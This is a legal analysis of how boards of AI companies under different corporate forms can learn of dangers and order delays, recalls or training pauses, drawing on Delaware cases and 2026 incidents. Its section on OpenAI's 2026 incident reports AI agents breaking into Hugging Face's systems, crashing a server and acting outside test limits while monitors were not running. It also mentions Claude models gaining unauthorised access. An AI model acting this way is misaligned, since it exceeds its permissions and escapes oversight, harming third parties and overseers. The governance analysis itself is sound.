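The classic authority for making profit the goal is Dodge v. Ford, which Michigan's supreme court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although his company had plenty of cash. He wanted to expand and sell cars more cheaply, and spoke openly of sharing the benefits with workers and customers. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million, reasoning that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But it refused to block his expansion, because judges are not business experts.

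Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar view in eBay v. Newmark (2010). The two men who controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, wanted to preserve its public-service culture after their deaths. They adopted a plan that would dilute the holdings of anyone who bought a large block of shares. eBay, which owned about 28% of the company, challenged the plan and won. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot defend a policy that openly aims not to increase the company's value for its stockholders, but it did not order craigslist to charge for more ads.

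In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), an Illinois appeals court ruled the other way. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install lights for night games, although every other major-league team had them. A stockholder sued, alleging that Wrigley refused because he cared about the neighbourhood and thought baseball was a daytime sport. The court dismissed the case because the stockholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Although Wrigley had apparently acted for other reasons, the court offered a business reason for his decision, suggesting that a decline in the neighbourhood might eventually hurt attendance and the value of the ballpark.

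These cases suggest that courts rarely check whether a decision will make money. Directors face legal trouble mainly when they say they are not trying to make money for stockholders, and even then a court may leave their main business decisions alone.

Directors have less freedom once they have decided to sell the company for cash. In Revlon (1986), the directors of a cosmetics company agreed to sell it to one bidder for $57.25 a share, although a rival offering $56.25 had promised to top any bid. They chose this buyer partly because it had agreed to support the value of notes held by some of the company's lenders. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may consider other groups if this also benefits stockholders, but after a cash sale the stockholders no longer own any of the company, so they gain nothing from its good relations with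 lenders.

An ordinary AI corporation that had put itself up for sale for cash could not accept a lower bid from a buyer it trusted to handle its models more safely. Holding a release or pausing training does not create this problem, because the company continues and its stockholders may benefit later.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a safety stop lowers the value of the shares. Directors are supposed to consider long-term value, and a disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers and staff. Laster writes that directors "can and should" consider effects on society when they decide what will make the company valuable in the long run, and that a company that does profound harm may become a "pariah". He adds that directors do not have to keep a company going forever, giving the example of a buggy-whip maker that sells itself before cars take over.

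The argument also fails when a launch would be illegal. Laster considers directors disloyal if they knowingly break the law for profit, even if the stockholders gain. He rejects some economists' suggestion that a company should break a regulation if the profit exceeds the fine. So if a release would violate California's AI safety law, for example, the directors of an ordinary corporation have to stop it.

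### Stockholders who own the whole economy

In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, Meta stockholder James McRitchie tried to use the idea of shareholder value against the company, which he thought was harming the public. He pointed out that institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares and usually owned stakes in many other companies. Their returns depend mostly on the economy as a whole. He argued that if Meta made money by harming the economy, it made these investors poorer, and its directors were breaching their duty to them.

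McRitchie's complaint drew on leaked documents, including an internal finding that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Laster, the judge, dismissed the case without a trial. He held that directors owe duties to stockholders only as investors in the company they direct. He wrote that the harm a business does to outsiders is "a serious concern", but that regulation is a better way to deal with it, partly because companies could incorporate elsewhere if Delaware used its corporate law for this purpose. He also cited a warning by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that directors who served investors' whole portfolios might cut output and raise prices, because investors often own shares in competing companies.

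A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from an AI catastrophe than from a cancelled launch. After this ruling, it cannot use that fact to force an ordinary Delaware corporation to stop.

It is less clear whether directors may choose to stop for this reason. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that they may, but criticizes the ruling's broad language for casting doubt on that freedom. The law professors Jeffrey Gordon and Jack Coffee had earlier argued that the business judgment rule would protect directors who considered investors' wider portfolios. Coffee thought exculpation clauses would also help, if the directors were independent and could give a credible rationale.

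But Laster also wrote that if McRitchie had been right about the law, Meta's exculpation clause would not have protected its directors, because deliberately pursuing the wrong goal could be bad faith. Under the same reasoning, directors of an ordinary corporation could be personally liable if they knowingly sacrifice the company for the wider economy. They would face less legal risk if they could honestly say the danger also threatened the company.

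A company can avoid the problem by changing its charter. Laster describes three ways: limiting the company's purpose, restricting its directors' powers, or stating directly whom they must serve. The rule OpenAI agreed to with California, that safety decisions be based only on its mission, is a change of this kind.

### What the PBC statute requires

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not need a business reason to protect the public. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the public's interests with the stockholders', but does not specify how much weight each should get. Anthropic says this gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh effects on the public, for example when deciding whether to deploy an AI system.

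The standard of review is lenient. Directors satisfy their duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict unless it would be one in an ordinary corporation. Unless the directors have a conflict or the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance the interests is not bad faith or disloyalty, so an exculpation clause can cover it. A PBC director can therefore say openly that she voted to cancel a profitable launch to protect the public.

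Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore opened these suits to far more investors, because 2% of the company would be worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is not listed, so the 2% threshold still applies there, and the OpenAI Foundation meets it with the 26% stake that Stokel-Walker reports.

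An investor could use such a suit to complain that the directors had ignored profits when they ordered a stop. A group of employees or a charity with $2 million of Anthropic's shares could also sue, on the grounds that a launch was approved without regard for the public. Courts would judge the directors by the same lenient standard in both cases. Anyone suing on the company's behalf would also need to have owned shares at the time of the decision, so nobody could buy shares afterwards just to challenge it.

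The PBC form also gives directors more freedom in a sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's 2022 offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. He said a PBC charter is meant to avoid that situation. The 2026 court ruling that Cooley described supports his view, because it held that the Revlon duty does not apply to a PBC.

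### Doubts that the PBC duty binds anyone

Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Berkeley Law professor Gadinis argued in a 2026 Fortune article that the company's mission "needs machinery".

The statute gives them good reason to worry. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to the people a PBC is supposed to benefit. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, and the board chooses the goals and the measures of success. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company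 is governed" when it has to disclose so little.

Fan and Nguyen propose instead that the law require every AI startup to have an AI safety committee on its board. They also ask whether companies that write public goals into unusual structures risk neglecting ordinary governance. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has more confidence in the PBC form and has called for its wider use, according to Laster.

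The doubters are right that the statute will not make an unwilling board stop. But investors also cannot easily use the balancing duty to force a launch, which helps a board that wants to stop. A company can strengthen the duty, since section 365 allows a charter to treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty. Directors could then owe damages for ignoring the public, but also for ignoring the stockholders, and fear of the latter might make a board more reluctant to order an expensive stop.

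### Duties of nonprofit directors

A nonprofit's directors do not have to balance its purpose against anyone's profit. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), a dispute over a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who run a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. This duty is stricter than a PBC's because a charity's money is only a means to its purpose. As with a business, courts do not second-guess a charity's valid decisions. A charity has no stockholders to enforce these duties, so a state's attorney general usually does.

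Lawyers writing in LegalTech News doubted that OpenAI's nonprofit board could legally put "all of humanity" ahead of the investors and employees of its for-profit subsidiary. Their doubt seems too strong, because the subsidiary had told investors that the mission came first. The investors were also not stockholders of the nonprofit, and the cases Laster reviews hold that directors generally owe people with contracts only what the contracts promise.

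A nonprofit that controls a company with outside stockholders faces a further risk. Laster notes that a controlling stockholder must not knowingly, or through gross negligence, harm the company or its other stockholders when it votes. If the OpenAI Foundation replaced the company's directors to force an expensive halt, investors might sue the foundation for breaching this duty. The foundation could answer that they had invested in a company whose charter puts the mission first in safety decisions.

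### One cancelled launch under four legal forms

Suppose a board cancels a launch it expects to earn $5 billion, because tests suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will help someone cause mass deaths. The directors have studied the tests, questioned the staff, and have no conflicts of interest. The company is worth $1.5 trillion, and such a disaster would destroy it and do $10 trillion of damage to other people.

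In an ordinary corporation, a stockholder could argue that cancelling the launch was bad for the company. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs stockholders $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, which is less than the $5 billion the launch would earn. The expected damage to other people is $10 billion, but directors may consider it only so far as it affects the company. If the chance of disaster were above 1 in 300, cancelling would be better even for the stockholders.

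The stockholder could not win with this calculation alone, because nobody can measure the chance of a disaster precisely and a court would not replace the directors' estimate with its own. He would have to prove that the directors were grossly negligent, had a conflict or acted in bad faith. If the company had an exculpation clause, he could not get damages for gross negligence. His best evidence would be minutes in which the directors agreed that the launch was good for the company but cancelled it for the sake of humanity. If the minutes showed that they were worried about lawsuits and regulation, he would have to prove that these reasons were a pretence.

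In a PBC, the same admission would do the directors little harm. The stockholder would need enough shares to sue, and would then have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have approved the decision. A sensible person could plainly approve giving up $5 billion to avoid $10 billion of expected damage to other people. The stockholder would have a better case if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, because the expected damage to others would then be only $10,000. Even then, an exculpation clause would normally protect the directors from damages, and a court would be very reluctant to order them to release a model they thought dangerous.

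If a PBC's charter makes safety decisions depend only on the mission, the lost $5 billion would be legally irrelevant. The stockholder would have to show that the directors had not really acted for the mission, or that the decision was not about safety. Directors who used safety as an excuse to cancel an unpopular product could lose on that point.

He could also argue that the clause is invalid because it tells directors to ignore financial interests, which the PBC statute requires them to balance. Section 361 of the Delaware Code supports this argument by giving the PBC rules priority over general corporation law where the two differ. But Laster thinks charters can redirect directors' duties, although he was discussing ordinary corporations. Delaware's attorney general also accepted nearly the same commitments from OpenAI as California's did, but her approval would not bind a court.

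A nonprofit would have no stockholders who could sue the directors. An attorney general who objected would have to show that the directors served themselves, failed to inform themselves or abandoned the charity's purpose. The $5 billion would matter only as money the charity could have spent on its work. If the charity's purpose was to make AI benefit humanity, the attorney general would probably find it easier to challenge the launch than the cancellation.

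If a company controlled by the nonprofit owned the model, that company's investors could still sue its directors under the rules for its legal form. At OpenAI, the investors would have to overcome the mission-only clause.

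## Learning of a danger in time

The directors in that example had studied the test results before they voted. Most directors work part-time, meet a few times a year and learn about a product mainly from the managers they supervise. OpenAI's 2023 board complained that Altman had withheld information from it. Delaware law requires directors to set up a way to hear about serious dangers, but courts punish only the worst failures. A board can therefore satisfy the law and still learn of a danger too late.

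### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's compliance with the law. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

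A stockholder can make a Caremark claim by showing either that the directors never tried to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or that they had one but knowingly stopped watching it or ignored its warnings. Since the Delaware Supreme Court decided Stone v. Ritter in 2006, both failures have counted as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect the directors from damages.

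Most of these claims fail before trial. Zurn (2026) dismissed one in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explaining that a stockholder has to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A flawed system, a slow response or even gross negligence is not enough. If the claim is that directors ignored warnings, the warnings must have been clear, reached the directors and concerned something similar to what later went wrong.

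The claim also belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder can bring the claim instead only if he gives specific facts showing that too many directors cannot judge the matter impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. He has to do this at the start of the case, often using only the board minutes and reports that the company has handed over.

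Courts also distinguish between legal risk and business risk. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but they have wide discretion over how much business risk to accept. Zurn cites a 2022 decision in which the court noted that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

This distinction could protect the directors of an AI company, because few laws limit how dangerous a model may be. If they ignored a report that a model had become much better at hacking, they could say they had misjudged a business risk. That defence would be harder to make if the report also showed that the company was breaking its published safety framework, because California can penalise a company for that.

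Courts are stricter about "mission critical" dangers, meaning those that could both kill customers and ruin the company. The legal test is still bad faith, but a judge will infer it more readily from a board's silence. A director of a conglomerate might honestly not have thought about the safety of one minor product, but a director of a company that makes only food can hardly claim not to have thought about food poisoning. A frontier AI company depends on a single technology, which Anthropic's prospectus describes as a possible threat to humanity, so a court would probably treat model safety as mission critical.

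### Blue Bell's ice cream

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, was one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015, listeria bacteria spread from its plants into its ice cream, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The shutdown left it so short of cash that it had to accept a private equity investment that reduced existing stockholders' share of the company, according to Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*. Jack Marchand, a stockholder, sued the directors and two executives.

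According to JD Supra, inspectors criticised conditions at the plants between 2009 and 2014, and tests came back positive for listeria. Management knew of these problems but left them out of its reports to the board. The directors did receive some favourable news about food safety.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in September 2018. Blue Bell had safety manuals, cleaning procedures and outside inspections, so the court thought Marchand was really complaining that these controls had worked badly. Food Safety News (2019) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court sharply disagreed. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process requiring management to report on it, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. In June 2019 all five judges agreed that the case could go ahead.

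Blue Bell's controls did not help its directors because the controls belonged to management. The law requires directors to make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that brings information to the board. An AI company's test teams, safety framework and monitoring software, however good, would not meet this requirement if nobody had to report their findings to the directors.

The court ruled only that Marchand had alleged enough for the case to continue, not that Blue Bell's directors were liable. That is still important for a stockholder, because a case that gets this far usually settles.

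### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Morgan Zurn, the judge who later dismissed the 2026 case, described the board's conduct in a 2021 ruling based on the stockholders' complaint and Boeing's board records.

Before the crashes, no committee of Boeing's board oversaw aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The full board did not regularly discuss safety, and management decided when to report on it. Employees could raise safety concerns inside the company, but nothing ensured that serious ones reached the directors.

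The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, wrote to the directors about it a week later. The board first discussed it on 23 November, in an optional telephone call. Management assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. When newspapers reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, Muilenburg told the directors that the reports were wrong.

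For more than four months, while airlines continued to fly the aircraft, the directors did not commission anyone to check his account. In February 2019 they considered an investigation of their own but decided to wait until the regulators had finished theirs. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing another 157 people.

The board acted after the second crash. In April it formed a temporary committee to review how Boeing designed aircraft, and in August it created a permanent safety committee. It removed Muilenburg as chairman in October and dismissed him as chief executive in December, nine months after the crash. He left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. By then regulators around the world had grounded the 737 MAX, so his dismissal did not protect any passengers, though it may have helped Boeing repair its relations with regulators and customers.

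In September 2021 Zurn allowed the stockholders to pursue both kinds of oversight claim. They had adequately alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash and that it then ignored the crash as a warning. David Calhoun, the director who replaced Muilenburg, had said publicly that the board met very soon after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the aircraft, but according to the complaint it did neither. Zurn thought such statements also counted against the directors, because they suggested that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

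Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) placed the *Boeing* ruling in a series of cases in which product-safety disasters exposed independent directors to possible personal liability. Boeing's directors paid little themselves, because their insurers covered the $237.5 million settlement agreed in November 2021. The money went to Boeing because the claim belonged to the company, and the victims' families had to seek compensation separately.

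The settlement also required Boeing's safety committee to consist of independent directors and receive regular reports. At least three directors had to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board.

### A well-informed board and four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it or recorded removing them. Stockholders sued the directors again.

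This time the board had been monitoring safety. Zurn found that between January 2022 and July 2024 the safety committee met at least 23 times and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. Boeing also had procedures for informing directors of significant incidents, within 24 hours if possible. The stockholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with supposed warnings from the board's papers.

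Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Most of the reports described general risks, such as inexperienced workers and defective parts from a supplier, and explained what management was doing about them. She reasoned that treating every such report as a warning would punish directors for the thorough reporting that the law encourages. This is a sensible rule for AI boards too, because it lets directors ask for more information about a model's dangers without becoming liable for everything they are told.

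But the reports did not prevent the accident. The board's papers in 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the US aviation regulator had opened formal actions against Boeing, but the stockholders could not show that the papers explained what the actions were about. According to a plea agreement that Boeing later signed, several actions since 2019 had concerned its rules for removing parts, and its records of parts removal were inadequate in the door plug case. Boeing's staff presumably knew what the actions concerned, but directors who saw only a summary had no particular reason to ask.

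The more specific reports, on false or mistaken sign-offs of factory work, showed that the problem had not improved between 2021 and 2023 despite new training and better tools. Zurn thought this showed that management was working on a known risk, and under a test of bad faith she was surely right. A director trying to prevent an accident, rather than avoid liability, might have seen three years without improvement as a reason to slow production.

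### OpenAI's incident in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body set up by the UN General Assembly, called the incident an early warning of one way that humans could lose control of AI. The dates below come from that paper and from Not For Private Gain, whose lawyers drew on OpenAI's technical report.

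| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's staff notice unauthorised activity by agents but do not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
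| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its own models were behind the attack, and found out only after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In May the staff did not know what they were seeing, so they had little to pass on to a board. By 27 June they had connected the activity with a particular test and judged that the test could continue, and a director could have questioned that judgement.

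The decision to resume on 7 July would have been an even better time to ask the directors. The tests had already been interrupted, so a longer delay would have lost some research time but disappointed no customers. OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

OpenAI involved the SSC once it knew what had happened. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Later that month it said it was also working with CrowdStrike, a security company, and with METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour by AI models. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on the stricter controls it had introduced and their effects.

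All of this came after the attack. Public accounts up to September 2026 do not show whether anyone told the SSC about the activity in May, the advice of 27 June or the decision to resume tests. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed some matters even after the technical report. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain how it kept the committee informed, and suggested doing so in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October.

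If the committee did not know, the directors would probably not be liable under Delaware's rules. They had a safety committee, so a stockholder could hardly say they had never tried to set up a system, and they could not have ignored warnings they did not receive. But they all know about the July attack now. If OpenAI's agents break out of a test in a similar way again, a stockholder could compare the July attack with the Lion Air crash and ask what the directors did after the attack.

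Even a fully informed committee might have been unsure of its powers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the model mainly responsible was used only for internal research, so there was no release to halt. The committee would have had to rely on its vaguer approval right or ask the company's board to stop the tests.

### Incident reports and risk reports

Incident reports let directors learn of individual events soon after they happen. If OpenAI had followed Boeing's 24-hour rule and counted the suspicious activity as an incident, the SSC would have heard about the 27 June advice by 28 June, nine days before the tests resumed. At Blue Bell, the same rule would have alerted the directors to a positive listeria test long before anyone died.

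Incident reporting fails if no one recognises the incident. OpenAI's staff did not recognise one in May, so a rule covering "serious" incidents would have produced no report. A board can reduce this problem by defining in advance what must be reported, without requiring anyone to judge how serious it is. It could, for example, require a report whenever a model gains access that its test was not supposed to allow, even if no harm follows. Such a rule would produce many trivial reports, and the directors would need staff to sort them.

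California's AI safety law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's lawyers might have had to decide whether the deception provision applied. A report to the state does not automatically go to the directors, who would have to ask for a copy.

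Risk reports arrive on a schedule, whether or not anyone thinks there is an emergency. Anthropic already writes them under its Responsible Scaling Policy. They suit dangers that build up slowly, such as the one at Blue Bell, which lasted for years, but they are less useful when events move fast. OpenAI's agents began the unauthorised activity on 12 May, and the company made its public statement ten weeks later, on 21 July, so a quarterly report could have missed the whole episode.

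A risk report also reflects what its writers think is important. Boeing's managers considered the 737 MAX safe after the first crash, and would probably have written the same in a report. Directors therefore need to know what the writers did not examine. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but, as Not For Private Gain noted, the company admitted that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A report based on the monitors would have shown nothing unusual, which would have been misleading unless the report also listed the tests that were not monitored.

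### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's work on the same terms as employees, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Until then, evaluators had usually tested a model for a limited time with whatever access the company gave them. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents only after the attack.

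An evaluator with staff-level access might have seen the unauthorised activity in May, but he probably would not have understood it, since OpenAI's own engineers did not. He would have had a better chance in late June. By then the staff had identified the test involved, and he would only have had to disagree with them about whether to continue.

His disagreement would not have reached the SSC unless he had a right to go to the directors. Blue Bell also had outside inspectors, but their findings went no further than management. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can warn a company but cannot stop it. Having an evaluator report directly to the directors would partly address this weakness, because a board can stop the company. The directors would also need to control the evaluator's contract, since management might otherwise replace an evaluator who complained too often.

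### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a danger before anyone writes a report. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said after the Hugging Face attack that "related incidents have been happening for a while". An employee who believed this in June could have told the SSC, if they knew how to reach it and did not fear for their job.

California's AI safety law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal process for such reports and to share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors accused of wrongdoing in a report do not have to receive it. This process bypasses the chief executive, which makes it valuable to a board that suspects him of filtering its information.

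The reporting process is also slow. If an employee had reported the first signs in mid-May, the company could have waited until mid-August to pass the report on, almost a month after Hugging Face made the break-in public. A board can avoid that delay by asking for urgent reports to go straight to the chair of its safety committee. The legal protection also applies only if the employee has reasonable grounds to believe there is a serious danger to the public, and few people at OpenAI seem to have had such grounds in May.

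Boeing's experience suggests that directors can misread such a channel. After the 737 MAX crashes, the company set up Speak Up, a programme for employees to report unsafe practices confidentially. In December 2023 the safety committee learned that reports had fallen since the previous year. This could have meant that the factories were safer or that employees had stopped trusting the programme. The door plug blew off the following month. The stockholders' complaint described several employees who said they had suffered retaliation, but it did not allege that the board knew about them.

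### News from other companies

OpenAI learned from the victim what its agents had done. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Its existing checks had not found these cases.

A board can order this search without inside information. When a rival reports an accident, the directors can ask management whether the same thing has happened at their own company, and ask to see how it checked. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's directors had a stronger reason to ask, because Boeing had made the aircraft, but they accepted management's answer without asking for the evidence.

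## Choosing the measure: delay, withdrawal, pause or closure

Once directors learn of a danger, they have to decide how much to stop. A short delay needs little evidence because the company can end it if the alarm proves false, but closing a business needs far more. Companies in other industries have used severe measures, and Anthropic and OpenAI both used milder ones in 2026. Managers or an owner made most of these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence of which measures work than of what boards will do.

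### Restricting access: Claude Mythos Preview

The mildest measure is to delay a model or offer it only to selected users. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). This allowed them to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

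When Anthropic decided to restrict the release, nobody had been harmed and the main evidence of risk was the company's own tests. Such evidence is enough to justify a release hold, because no customer depends on the product yet. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

Anthropic said it could not offer such models widely until it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model. In June it released a newer model in two forms. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards against dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and gave Mythos 5, without those safeguards, to a few trusted partners. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class.

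Anthropic has not said who made the decision. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, says only that its capabilities "led us to decide" against general release. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card, the company's safety framework did not require the restriction. Management probably made the decision at its own discretion, though it may have consulted the board. Management can also end a hold that it adopts voluntarily.

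The restriction did not apply to Anthropic's own staff, who used the model widely, often giving it more permissions and involving humans less than they had with earlier models. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview examined whether a model might tamper with the systems or decisions of the organisation using it, a danger that the restriction did not remove.

### Recall: Tylenol in 1982

A recall needs stronger evidence than a delay because customers already rely on the product. In the last days of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, which made the painkiller, first recalled the affected batches. On 5 October, after a separate poisoning with strychnine in California, it recalled all Tylenol capsules in the United States, about 31 million bottles worth more than $100 million at retail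 prices.

The deaths proved the danger, but nobody knew how far it extended. The poisoned bottles came from different factories, which suggested that someone had tampered with them in shops. James Burke, the chairman and chief executive, decided on the national recall with a small group of executives. By his later account, the FBI had advised against it for fear of encouraging imitators. Histories of the recall credit Burke and his team rather than the board.

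Johnson & Johnson could reverse the recall quickly because it had a remedy. Tylenol capsules returned in November in packages with three seals. The brand's share of the painkiller market had fallen from about 35% to 8%, but it recovered most of the loss within a year. But in February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned capsule, and the company stopped selling any over-the-counter capsules. An AI board that lifts a hold because of a new safeguard should expect to review that safeguard.

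### Permanent withdrawal: Vioxx in 2004

The danger of Vioxx, an arthritis drug made by Merck, was harder to recognise. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so no single case could show that the drug was responsible.

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In March 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. This was possible, but the trial had no placebo group and could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. Merck added the findings to the drug's label in April 2002 and continued to sell it. It did not complete a large trial designed to settle the question.

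The answer came from a trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon growths. On 23 September 2004 Merck learned that the trial's outside safety monitors wanted to stop it, because patients on Vioxx were having about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide a week later, four and a half years after the first warning. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003. Merck's shares fell by about 27% in a day, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits.

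Merck's management, led by the chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, decided to withdraw Vioxx. The directors later commissioned an investigation by a former judge, who cleared the senior executives in 2006. Merck could in principle have reversed the withdrawal. Advisers to the American drug regulator voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 to allow Vioxx back on sale, but Merck never brought it back.

The evidence in 2000 may not have justified a withdrawal, but it justified a trial to test Merck's explanation. Directors of AI companies are likely to hear similar explanations, for example that a model cheated only because the test was badly designed. They can ask what result would prove the explanation wrong and who is looking for it.

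### Pausing training: OpenAI in August 2026

A training pause can begin before a model has any outside users, so the evidence for it has to come from tests and from incidents inside the company. OpenAI had both in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, reported that the company had concluded from early tests the night before that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

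The main pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It lasted two weeks and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), followed the Hugging Face attack. The Astra finding led to further restrictions. Most of the details below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | Condition for resuming |
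|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Case by case | A more limited and secure way to run code, with further changes for some work |
| Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | After two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
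| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | As each piece of work complied | Isolation from other systems, restricted access and monitoring |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Not published |

OpenAI continued work on products and other research during the pause. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development for safety reasons.

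OpenAI's announcements do not say who ordered the pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves management's decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates, so Sam Altman or his delegate probably gave the order. Altman publicly defended the pause, telling the newsletter writer Alex Heath that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*.

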